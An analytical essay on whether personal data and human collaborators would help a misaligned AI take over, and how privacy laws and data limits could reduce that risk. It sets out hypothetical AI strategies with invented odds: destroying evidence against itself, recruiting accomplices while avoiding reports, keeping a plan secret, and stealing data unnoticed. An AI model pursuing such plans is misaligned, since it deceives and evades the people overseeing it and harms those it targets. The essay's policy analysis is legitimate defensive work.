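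The best public model still falls short of a professional on most of these projects, but a year earlier the best one would have fallen short on nearly all of them. An AI that needs a design or an animation has less and less reason to hire someone, and each job it does itself involves one fewer person who might ask questions. The index covers work that a client can judge from the finished product. It doesn't measure whether an AI can win a colleague's trust, and doing well on it wouldn't give an AI legal standing.

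### A worked comparison

In a simple model for comparing data with human collaborators, an AI has to find a target and then act on it. "Finding" covers the first three steps from data to power (getting data, linking it and inferring something useful), and "acting" is the fourth. If *f* is the chance of finding the target and *a* is the chance of acting successfully once the AI has found it, the chance of success is *f* × *a*. All the figures below are invented.

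In the physical case, the AI is trying to get rid of a backup drive that holds evidence against it, and must find out which building the drive is in. It has a 0.5 chance of finding the drive but only a 0.05 chance of getting it removed, because it has no body. In the digital case, the AI is trying to alter a file and must find out whose account can open it. It has a 0.5 chance of finding the target and a 0.9 chance of acting. Personal data raises *f*, the chance of finding the target, to 0.9 in both cases. Collaborators raise *a*, the chance of acting, to 0.5 in the physical case and 0.95 in the digital one.

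| What the AI has | Physical aim | Digital aim |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Data | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Collaborators | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

For the physical aim, collaborators add 22.5 percentage points and data adds 2. For the digital aim, data adds 36 points and collaborators add 2.5. Neither resource is simply better. If data raises *f* to *f*′ and collaborators raise *a* to *a*′, data is worth more when

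*f*′/*f* > *a*′/*a*,

that is, when it multiplies its own factor by more. Here data multiplies the chance of finding the target by 1.8. Collaborators multiply the chance of acting by 10 in the physical case and by about 1.06 in the digital one.

The effects of the two resources also multiply. For the physical aim, the separate gains add up to 24.5 percentage points, but having both adds 42.5. The data adds 2 points for an AI working alone and 20 for one that already has collaborators, raising the latter's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.45. The drug cartel and the armed group that gained most from phone records already had people ready to act on what they learned, so their results are a poor guide to what the same records would do for an AI on its own.

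Since no chance can exceed 1, the lower factor has more room to improve. An AI that can already find its target half the time can at most double its chances of success with perfect data. If the target were well hidden and the AI had only a 0.01 chance of finding it, data that raised this to 0.3 would multiply its chances of success by 30, which is more than collaborators would add even for the physical aim. But the overall chance of success would still be only 0.015 without someone able to act.

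For the five utility commissioners, *f* is already close to 1, so location data adds almost nothing. A cooperative aide could help the agent more than any file of personal data.

The two resources overlap more than the model assumes. Data can also improve the acting, for example by making a forged invoice more convincing, and collaborators can improve the finding, as the Coinbase workers did. An insider who raised *f* from 0.5 to 0.9 as well as raising *a* would give the AI the full 0.45 for the physical aim without any purchased data. The table leaves out this advantage of well-placed people.

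### Accomplices can give the plan away

The table also leaves out the risk that accomplices will expose the plan. If an AI has 20 accomplices and each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

If exposure ruins the plan, the AI's chance of achieving the physical aim with collaborators falls from 0.25 to 0.09, which is still twice its chance with data alone. For the digital aim, 20 accomplices would reduce its chance from 0.475 to 0.17, far below the 0.45 it had with no help. Even a single accomplice would reduce it to 0.451 (0.475 × 0.95) and so would hardly be worth the risk. An AI with a digital aim should therefore prefer to work alone, and people who watch for human conspirators might miss it.

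The real odds of secrecy could be better or worse than 36 percent. Recruits who share a grievance may all keep quiet for the same reason, which would make secrecy more likely than the formula implies. But a 5 percent risk may be too low for a long plan, because each month brings new chances to quarrel, boast or get caught. The risk also matters less if the AI needs secrecy for only a few hours.

A collaborator who knows that the AI is misaligned is also a threat to it, because they can tell its developers, who can shut it down. The AI may therefore have to keep paying for their silence. Coerced recruits are even more dangerous, since they would welcome a safe way out. Hired strangers know much less, so they can reveal less. Once an AI has downloaded a leaked file, however, it doesn't need anyone's continued cooperation to keep it.

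### Using data to choose recruits

An AI could reduce the drawbacks of using human accomplices by choosing them well, and data may be more useful for this than for finding targets. Only a small share of people would knowingly help an AI against other people, and an AI that asks the wrong person reveals its intentions.

Suppose 10,000 people have access that the AI wants, and 20 of them, or one in 500, would help. Suppose also that 10 percent of the people who refuse report the offer. If *p* is the chance that the next person approached would help and *r* the chance that someone who refuses reports it, the AI finds a recruit before anyone reports it with probability

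*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

If the AI picks people at random, its chance of finding a recruit before someone reports it is about 2 percent. If it has data that correctly flags 16 of the 20 willing people but also flags 10 percent of the rest, or 998 people, about one in 63 of those flagged would help. This would raise its chance of finding a recruit sevenfold, to 14 percent. It would still have only about a 2 percent chance of getting two recruits, and practically no chance of getting 20.

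The reporting rate matters as much as the data. If only 1 percent of those who refused reported the offer, the AI's chance of gaining a first recruit would be 17 percent without data and 62 percent with it. Many people might well dismiss the message as a scam or a joke rather than report it. A company that made such offers easy to report, and thanked employees for doing so, could therefore remove much of the advantage the data gives the AI.

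A flag this good is also hard to get. Brokers' labels for people who influence technology purchases were no better than chance, and willingness to betray an employer is much rarer and better hidden. Someone's private messages would be better evidence of it, and so might their conversations with the AI itself. Most of the known American spies who started after 1990 volunteered, so an AI that talks to millions of people may not need to search. It could wait for someone to say they would like AI to take over, then find out whether they meant it and whether they had access to anything useful.

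### Stronger AI, and robots

As AI improves, it finds more targets unaided, so data adds less. If *f* is already 0.85, using data to raise it to 0.9 multiplies the chance of success by only 1.06. Better AI also raises *a* for digital aims, where collaborators already add little. Human help stays valuable longest for physical aims, because better reasoning doesn't give an AI the physical means to act.

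Robots could change that. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Suppose robots raise the AI's chance of acting in the physical case from 0.05 to 0.5 without any human help, and collaborators could then raise it only to 0.6. With *f* at 0.5, the AI's chance of success is 0.25 alone, 0.30 with collaborators and 0.45 with data, so data now adds more than collaborators do.

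Data would not necessarily stay ahead of collaborators. If the same AI can also find its target 85 percent of the time unaided, its chance of success is 42.5 percent alone, 45 percent with data and 51 percent with collaborators. Which kind of help adds more depends on whether machines get better first at finding things out or at physical work. In either case, the AI gains much less from outside help than it did before.

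An AI would also have to get control of the robots, which belong to someone else. It could break into them, and Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, a few shared flaws might make many of them vulnerable at once. Alternatively, an army or a company could already have put the AI in charge of its robots. This requires only the owner's consent, and an owner who expects to profit may give it without being bribed or deceived about anything except the AI's goals.

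The lack of legal standing might eventually stop being an obstacle too. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, gives its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Such a company could own robots and rent servers in its own name, and an AI running it would not need a human tenant to sign for the headquarters. But in the thought experiment, the company's original human owners and managers approved every step.

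## How far do current laws reduce the data an AI could reach?

A company run by an AI could open an account with a data broker, and most privacy laws would treat it like any other customer. Lawmakers wrote these laws to protect people from businesses, criminals and foreign governments, and hardly any mention AI. The laws could still limit what an AI obtains by leaving less data to find or by blocking ways of getting it.

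### Limits on collection

The best-known data minimization rule is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The rule lets an organization use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, but the organization chooses that purpose. To give forecasts, a weather app needs to know roughly which town its user is in. If its stated purposes also include advertising and its users tap "agree", its owner can argue that it needs much more data.

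Maryland's privacy law leaves less room for that argument because it lets a company collect only what is reasonably necessary to provide the product or service a person requested. The company may collect sensitive data, including precise location, only if that is strictly necessary. Installing a weather app, for example, is not a request for market research. The law took effect in October 2025 but has covered companies' handling of data only since April 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect.

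The evidence on the GDPR is mixed. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors for visitors from the EU just after the law took effect, but the number had recovered by the end of 2018. According to the 2022 estimates, advertising auctions broadcast the average European's data about half as often as the average American's. The GDPR may explain some of that gap, but a larger American advertising market might also explain some of it.

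European location data is still for sale. According to heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market*, the newest file that reporters obtained for *Targeting the EU* dates from July 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect. The data came from about 2.6 million phones used in Belgium, a country of nearly 12 million people (The Brussels Times' *Smartphone data on sale tracks EU officials, investigation shows*), though some of the phones may belong to visitors and some of the phone IDs may be fake. The European Commission responded by tightening its guidelines for staff, which suggests that it did not expect the law alone to protect them.

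Weak enforcement is one reason current laws don't do more to limit the data an AI could reach. The GDPR has no special rules for data brokers, and *Privacy Without Remedy* describes European regulators investigating them case by case, with little insight into how the companies work.

Since April 2021, Apple's own rules have required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and an app can't read the phone's advertising ID if the user refuses. A year later, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users agreed. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and confirmed that it blocked access to the ID. But many apps still collected other details that could distinguish one phone from another, and some broke Apple's rules by creating a substitute identifier.

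Some evidence suggests that the prompt also reduced harm. Bian, Pagel and colleagues estimated in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023) that a 10 percent larger share of iPhone users in an area led to about 3 percent fewer complaints of financial fraud. Complaints are an imperfect measure of fraud, but few other studies connect less tracking to less crime.

### Bans on sale

Maryland banned the sale of precise location data in 2025, and Oregon followed in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026)). Virginia's ban has applied since July 1. Companies there previously needed a person's consent to handle such data (Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026)). A ban is easier to enforce than a consent requirement, because nobody has to work out whether a person's tap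 on a pop-up counted as consent to a sale several companies later.

Virginia's law defines precise location as a position within a radius of 1,750 feet, according to Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog. That circle covers about 0.9 square kilometers, so a broker may still sell data showing which neighborhood a phone spends its nights in, but not which house. This would block the method that worked best in the Swiss re-identification study, because that method depended on looking up a home address.

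Virginia's ban covers only exchanges for money, whereas Maryland and Oregon also count exchanges for anything else of value as sales (TechFeed's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data*). Two Virginia companies could therefore still swap location files. The ban may also not cover advertising auctions, since the losing bidders receive a phone's position without paying for it. It is less clear whether a company could give away a free sample, because the law also forbids *offering* precise location data for sale, and a sample is a kind of offer.

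Together, the three states have just under 6 percent of the US population. In the rest of the country, the main restrictions come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has acted against location brokers one at a time. It reached settlements with X-Mode and InMarket in 2024, and finalized its orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January 2025. The Mobilewalla order bars the company from selling data that reveals where someone lives, and from keeping data it collects in advertising auctions for other uses. The Gravy Analytics order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

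These orders are strict, but each binds only the company it names. *Privacy Without Remedy* reports that 16 percent of the 522 brokers registered in California, or about 84, collect precise location. The FTC has also stopped some companies from supplying brokers, including General Motors, which cannot sell individual customers' data for five years.

### Restrictions on who may buy

Two American rules restrict data sales based on who the buyer is. One, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, forbids brokers to provide Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if, for example, someone based in one of those countries owns at least 20 percent of it.

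The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, names the same four countries plus Cuba and Venezuela. It covers companies other than data brokers too, but applies mostly to large amounts of data, such as precise locations for more than 1,000 American devices, or health or financial records on more than 10,000 people. It applies to any amount of data if the seller markets the data as being about federal employees, or if the data shows locations at listed government sites. State officials, such as the five utility commissioners, do not get this extra protection.

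The Justice Department also tried to stop those countries from getting the data through a third country. A broker that sells covered data to any other foreign buyer must include a contract term that bars resale to a forbidden country, and must report violations it learns of. Brokers asked less of the Duke researchers who bought data on American troops through a Singapore connection. But a buyer in Singapore could still place that order today by signing the contract, even if it didn't intend to comply.

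Many governments can freely buy commercial personal data. *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) describes Webloc, an American product that offers location records from up to 500 million devices. Its maker's customers include Hungary's domestic intelligence agency and El Salvador's police. US agencies buy commercial data too. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the US intelligence agencies published their first report on such purchases only in September 2026, and argues that federal law enforcement should have to disclose its purchases too.

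### Deletion in California

California's Delete Act is the most ambitious attempt to remove data that brokers already hold. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Since August 1, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, a broker that gets the same person's data again must delete it again and may not sell new data about that person.

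Clym, which sells compliance software, reports that only about 30 percent of registered brokers were processing deletion requests in the first week of August. By the start of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. At least one broker had deleted data for 99 percent of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 percent, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency. In November the agency reported more than 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each.

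Brokers reported those figures to the agency themselves, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) points out that a broker can accurately report a record as deleted while keeping data that the law exempts, data it collected from the person directly, and copies in backups. The exemption for public records matters most for finding people, because a broker that copied a home address from a property record may keep it.

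The platform also has only about 600,000 users so far, or about 1.5 percent of Californians. If the five commissioners worked in California and were no more likely than anyone else to sign up, there would be about a 93 percent chance that none of them had.

Location data is even harder to remove. Brokers often hold it under an advertising ID alone, so a deletion request with only a name and an email address won't match it. Slides from CalPrivacy (2026) show that by mid-July only a third of requests included an advertising ID or a similar code for a car or television. If that share has held, at most about 0.5 percent of Californians have sent a request that could match location data held this way.

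A broker that fails to delete personal data on request owes $200 per request per day, whether or not it has registered, according to the law firm Fenwick. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days would therefore cost $6 million. Actual fines can be much smaller. In September, a Virginia-based broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*).

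Brokers' record under earlier rules gives some reason for doubt. In late 2024 and early 2025, a California resident asked every broker on the state's registry for the data it held about them. Only 57 percent of the brokers the resident could reach replied (*Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*). This was one person's experience, but the law required every broker to answer. *Privacy Without Remedy* found that only 9 percent of registered brokers published all the statistics on privacy requests that the law demands. In a sample of 250 brokers' websites, 43 percent did not let people use all their privacy rights, and one made a visitor solve eight puzzles in a row to opt out.

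With DROP, people don't have to use those websites, and this may be its greatest benefit. Half of the brokers that published totals received fewer than 3,300 requests of any kind in 2024, so DROP has already brought many of them far more requests than they used to get.

From January 2027, Californians will also be able to make ordinary businesses delete data obtained from third parties, not just data collected directly from the consumer, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Companies often buy third-party data to fill out their customer records, so an AI agent with access to a company's database might find less in it.

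### Paying someone to remove the data

People outside California can send removal requests themselves or pay a service to do it. In 2024, Consumer Reports tested seven of these services on 32 volunteers and 13 people-search sites. After four months, the two best had removed 68 and 65 percent of the profiles, and the two worst 6 and 4 percent. Opting out by hand was faster, removing 70 percent of profiles within a week. Every volunteer still appeared on at least one site at the end.

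*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 71 people used four services for a month. The services removed 48.2 percent of the records they found, but only 41.1 percent of the records found were about the right person. Many of the others belonged to people who shared a name or other details with the participant. Most participants were students, who may have shorter records than older people. The researchers also found that 71.7 percent of the brokers that such services claim to cover had not registered with any of the four states that require it, so DROP might not reach them.

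Partial removal protects people less than these percentages suggest, because an AI may need only one copy. If *n* brokers hold the same fact and each deletes it with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − *dⁿ*.

With 13 sites and a removal rate of 68 percent, the chance that at least one copy survives is over 99 percent. Even at a 95 percent removal rate, it is about 49 percent. An AI would still have to find the surviving copy, which might be out of date, and a broker that buys from another will eventually lose the data if its supplier does. But deletion has to be nearly complete to hide a fact as widely copied as a home address. It works better for facts that only one or two brokers hold.

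### Fines for phone companies

Phone companies know where their customers are even if the customers install no apps. In April 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the largest American carriers nearly $200 million for sharing access to customers' locations without consent. AT&T's share was more than $57 million and Verizon's nearly $47 million, according to The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*.

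The carriers had contracts with companies that passed the locations on to others (Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026)). Checks on who was asking could be very weak. A Missouri sheriff located people by uploading irrelevant papers, including an insurance policy, when the system required proof of legal authority.

AT&T and Verizon argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before the FCC could fine them. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against them 8 to 1 because the FCC's orders are not binding on their own (JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026)). The carriers don't have to pay right away (Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026)). If they refuse, the Justice Department has to sue to collect.

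The ruling preserves the FCC's power to fine companies for selling location data, but it also confirms how slow that enforcement is. The fines may also be too small to deter a large carrier, since AT&T's $57 million fine equals about four hours of its revenue.

### Rules that never took effect

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many data brokers like credit bureaus. Anyone buying a person's income or credit history from these brokers would have needed a legally recognized reason, such as deciding on a loan or a job application. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

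Congress has tried several times to pass a general privacy law. A House committee approved a bill with data minimization rules in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and House leaders called off a committee vote on its successor in 2024. Uren wrote in April 2026 that federal privacy proposals had not progressed in recent years and called state bans on selling location data a practical place to start.

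The withdrawn broker rule might have hindered an AI more than some rules now in force. An agent that wanted data on a commissioner's debts to influence a vote would have had no lawful reason to buy it, whatever the agent's nationality. The agent could have lied about its purpose, but it would have had to keep up the lie with a seller that risked penalties for accepting it too easily.

### Would the rules bind an AI buyer?

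An AI has no property to lose, so a privacy law can restrain it only through someone who has property, usually the company that holds the data.

| Rule | Does it depend on who is buying? | What an AI could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization in the GDPR and Maryland | No | Data that companies can justify keeping, or keep illegally |
| State bans on selling precise location | No | Rougher locations, and precise ones from other states |
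| FTC orders | Mostly no | Data from companies without an order |
| 2024 foreign adversaries act and Justice Department rule | Yes | Anything on sale to buyers with no known tie to the named countries |
| California's Delete Act | No | Exempt records, and data on anyone who hasn't asked |
| FCC fines | No | Whatever carriers still share |

The simplest case is a ban on sale. If the five commissioners live in Virginia, a broker may not legally sell their precise locations to anyone, including an agent that poses convincingly as a marketing firm. But a ban stops only sellers who obey it. The journalists who named Navalny's poisoners bought phone records on a Russian black market. An AI might find similar sellers elsewhere, though it would then depend on criminals who could cheat or report it.

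The rules about foreign buyers would hardly affect the commission agent, because it would be buying in an American company's name. An AI running without permission could use a front company in a country that neither rule names. Adding "AI systems" to the list of forbidden buyers would not help much, because the broker sees only the company that places the order.

Rules that can penalize a data broker for selling to a Chinese front company might unintentionally hinder an AI too, because they give the broker a reason to ask who owns its customers. A foreign spy can answer with real papers and a real director, which an AI acting alone doesn't have.

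California's law comes closest to addressing AI directly. Brokers that register there must say whether they sold or shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). The public can see from this who may be training models on their data, but the requirement doesn't prohibit anything. It also concerns data that developers obtain, which is different from a model buying a file on someone. The agency has also found incorrect information in brokers' registrations.

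None of the rules on buying and selling data affect an AI that gets data through its job. An assistant that reads a commissioner's email does so with her permission, and DROP doesn't cover what people give a company directly. Data minimization could reduce the data in a company's customer database, but an inbox is useful to its owner partly because it keeps everything.

None of these laws can remove data that has already leaked. They can punish the company that lost it, and they can make future leaks smaller if they reduce how much data companies keep. The owner of National Public Data filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, within months of its files appearing online. But a Californian whose Social Security number was in those files may be able to use DROP to have it deleted from hundreds of brokers' records, and it will still be in every copy of the leak.

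## Does limiting data collection reduce the risk of an AI takeover?

Nobody can take back a leaked file, so the surest way to keep a record from an AI is never to create it. William Davidow, who once ran Intel's microprocessor division, and the journalist Michael Malone proposed large-scale limits on data collection in Scientific American's *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, apparently in 2020. They argued that AI relies on personal information, so putting it on a "data diet" would make it less intrusive and less powerful.

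Under Davidow and Malone's plan, people would own their data, and a trusted company would keep it in something like a safe-deposit box. A loan applicant would release the relevant facts to the lender for that one decision, and a government looking for a terrorist would need a warrant. The pair suggested the credit bureau Equifax as a possible keeper, which was an odd choice because hackers had stolen records on about 147 million people from it in 2017.

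Davidow and Malone worried mostly about companies and governments using AI to control people, and the systems they had in mind, such as those behind credit ratings, relied on personal records. Language models, by contrast, get much of their general ability from public text and code, so limiting the collection of personal data would leave them about as capable as before, though they would know less about particular people.

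### The case for a data diet

An AI trying to take control would have an advantage if it knew more about the people who could stop it than they knew about it. Berjon's *Principled Privacy* treats privacy as a question of power for this reason. It quotes a draft from the W3C, the web standards body: "asymmetries of information and of automation create commanding asymmetries of power." A misaligned AI could have both advantages, and limiting data collection would reduce its information advantage.

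Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a reason to think that defenses of this kind matter. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He thinks people can still change how easily the strongest AI could overpower the rest of the world.

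Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that try to find every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"), partly because a powerful AI could take over a system built to watch everyone. He thinks even imperfect armor could help, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI from trying. His examples include air filters, secure software and AI assistants that spot manipulation, but not privacy. Three months earlier, however, he had argued that the rise of AI makes privacy more urgent, according to The Daily Hodl's *Vitalik Buterin Says Rise of AI Means Need for Crypto Privacy* (2025). Limiting data collection also fits his description of armor, because it works without anyone having to identify the dangerous AI first and avoids creating databases that an AI could take over.

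People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still support limits on data collection, because people already misuse the same records. Suresh Venkatasubramanian gives examples in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*. A US jury found that Meta had illegally recorded health information about millions of women through Flo, a period-tracking app. Immigration officers have used medical and financial details that people gave the government on a promise of privacy. Venkatasubramanian describes a "surveillance ratchet", in which companies collect data to predict people's behavior, then sell it to others who want to make their own predictions. Early limits are more useful than late ones because this process runs in only one direction.

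The benefit against a takeover in particular depends on three quantities. Let *R* be the chance of a takeover without the measure, and *m* the share of that chance that would disappear if the AI had no private personal data. Let *e* be the share of that benefit that the measure would deliver in time. The measure then lowers the chance of a takeover by

*R* × *m* × *e*.

If *R* is 10 percent, *m* is 5 percent and *e* is 20 percent (all invented figures), the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. This is small, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently losing control is worth considerable trouble to avoid. Most objections to the data diet amount to claiming that *m* or *e* is close to zero.

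### Could an AI infer or steal the data anyway?

A very capable AI could infer some of the personal data it can't buy. It could also learn how to persuade people in general from public text, which no rule on data brokers would prevent. But it couldn't infer every private detail. If an engineer told one colleague in a private message that she would check the AI's logs on Thursday, the AI could guess from public sources that engineers check logs, but it would need the message to learn the day.

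Theft is a more serious problem for limiting data collection, because an AI that can break into a data broker doesn't need to buy the data. OpenAI has said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also describes a letter on AI and cyber defense whose signatories expect more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months.

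Having to steal data would still put the AI at greater risk of discovery. Buying a list or reading an inbox it has permission to read looks like ordinary business, but a break-in can set off an alarm. If each theft independently has a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of ten thefts is discovered is about 40 percent. Discovery matters only while people can still stop the AI, but an AI that nobody could stop would also have much less use for the data.

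### Deleting records and encrypting them

A company can protect its records from thieves by deleting them or by encrypting them, which scrambles them so that only someone with the key can read them. Encryption lets the company keep using the records, but it may not protect them forever. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there.

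The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and their statement doesn't show that anyone can now read a stolen customer database. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two earlier attacks, one on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and the other on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. But researchers expect attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

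A thief can therefore copy an encrypted file now and wait for a better way to decrypt it. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned in early December that adversaries are already doing this, according to a statement quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026). A company that improves its encryption in 2027 can't protect copies stolen in 2026, but deleting the records before the theft would have left nothing to decrypt.

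The difference between deleting data and encrypting it matters most for facts that stay useful for a long time. Five years of secrecy is enough for last week's phone locations but not for a Social Security number. Encryption also doesn't protect data from an AI agent authorized to read the decrypted records. But companies can't delete everything they encrypt, because they need some of it every day.

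### How quickly existing records go stale

Limiting data collection from tomorrow would not affect the data that companies and thieves already hold. Some of that data goes out of date each year as people move house or change jobs. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 15 percent of the records that are still accurate go out of date each year. If all collection stopped, the share still accurate after *t* years would be 0.85*ᵗ*.

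A real law would stop only part of the collection. If new records had previously just replaced the stale ones, and the law prevented a share *k* of new collection, the usable stock after *t* years would be

(1 − *k*) + *k* × 0.85*ᵗ*

of what it was at the start.

| Years since the law began | Usable stock if all collection stops | Usable stock if half of it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% |
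| 2 | 72% | 86% |
| 5 | 44% | 72% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |

AI may advance much faster than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, at least 85 percent of today's records would still be good when the first such systems arrived, even if all collection stopped on New Year's Day.

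An AI that can replace researchers may not be able to take over, so one that can may arrive later. Still, limiting data collection makes sense on any timeline only as a protection against human misuse, because its benefit against a takeover depends heavily on timing. Buterin likewise grants that his arguments for defensive measures become stronger the longer dangerous AI takes to arrive.

The 15 percent figure is also an average across kinds of records that go stale at very different rates. If 80 percent of location records went stale each year, only 4 percent would still be current after two years, so ending their collection could help fairly soon. Slowing AI development, which Lifland and colleagues want for other reasons, would give most records more time to go stale, though birth dates never do.

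### Rules that honest companies obey first

A ban on selling data could send buyers to criminals in the short run, because criminals would ignore it. But much of the data criminals sell was leaked or stolen from legitimate companies, so in the longer run criminals would have less new data to sell if those companies collected and kept less. For example, the hackers who broke into the location broker Gravy Analytics could take only the data it had kept.

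Companies are unlikely to collect much less data unless the law requires it. Narula (2025) argues that markets don't reward privacy, because people prefer convenience and are often unwilling to pay for privacy, while platforms make money from data. More data also improves a service, which draws users away from more private competitors. Better privacy technology doesn't help if nobody has a reason to adopt it.

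### Data that could help catch a rogue AI

Investigators need data too, so limiting its collection could hinder them. Suppose cloud companies had to check the identity of everyone who rents a large number of servers. The check would make it harder for an AI to run copies of itself beyond its developer's reach, and the police could trace a suspicious account to a person. But the companies would have to collect passports and payment records and keep them for some time, which a strict limit on collection could prevent. Without such a limit, a thief who stole these records could give another AI the documents it needs to pass the same check.

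Zero-knowledge proofs could ease this conflict. These cryptographic proofs let someone show that a fact is true, such as that they hold a valid passport, without revealing anything else. According to ForkLog, Buterin credits them with making privacy possible without trusting a third party. A cloud company could use them to turn away customers who have no passport without keeping copies of anyone's passport.

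This solution has two weaknesses. An AI that used a stolen passport might pass the check. If its servers then began attacking others, the company would have no name to give the police, unless the system let a court unlock one. Narula worries more broadly that "constant proving replaces constant disclosure". People would reveal less about themselves, but others could still control them by constantly demanding proof.

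Protecting privacy also conflicts only partly with tracing an AI. An AI doesn't carry a phone, so a broker's file of phone movements would seldom help anyone find it. Server logs, payment records and account registrations would be much more useful, and lawmakers could let companies keep those while restricting the sale of location data. People who unwittingly help an AI do carry phones, but the police can ask a court for their records, so brokers don't need to sell them.

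Data that could help an AI commit fraud is harder to limit, because banks also need some of a customer's history to spot impostors. If they had to delete it too soon, an AI using a stolen identity might find it easier to open an account or redirect a payment.

### Would the effort do more elsewhere?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than pursuing attackers when both are possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans could think of in advance.

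Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers. They call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. If such a pause reduced the chance of a takeover by even a tenth, from 10 percent to 9, the reduction would be ten times as large as the one from the data diet in the earlier example, which used invented figures.

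This is a good argument against alignment researchers becoming privacy campaigners. It is a weaker argument against privacy laws, because most of the people who work on those laws would not otherwise work on alignment. The laws also reduce fraud and stalking, so they don't have to be justified by takeover risk alone. Privacy and alignment do compete for politicians' attention, though, and if a legislature has time for only one bill to prevent an AI takeover, it shouldn't choose one about data brokers.

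Demski's objection applies mainly to AI that is far more capable than people. Before AI reaches that level, there may be systems that could take over with good information about their opponents but would fail without it. Limiting data collection would help most against those systems, but nobody knows whether they will exist, or for how long.

### Four narrower versions

Limiting data collection in general protects everyone's records equally, although most of them would not help an AI seeking power. Four narrower measures target particular people, records or ways of getting data.

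| Measure | What an AI would lose | When it would start to help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data about a few thousand key people | Home addresses, relatives and debts | Weeks to months | Removal fees, and possibly less scrutiny of officials |
| Ending the sale of precise location | Daily routines and private visits | Months to a few years | Lost income for apps and brokers |
| Keeping records for less time | Old files it might steal | At the first deletion | Less history for analysis and fraud checks |
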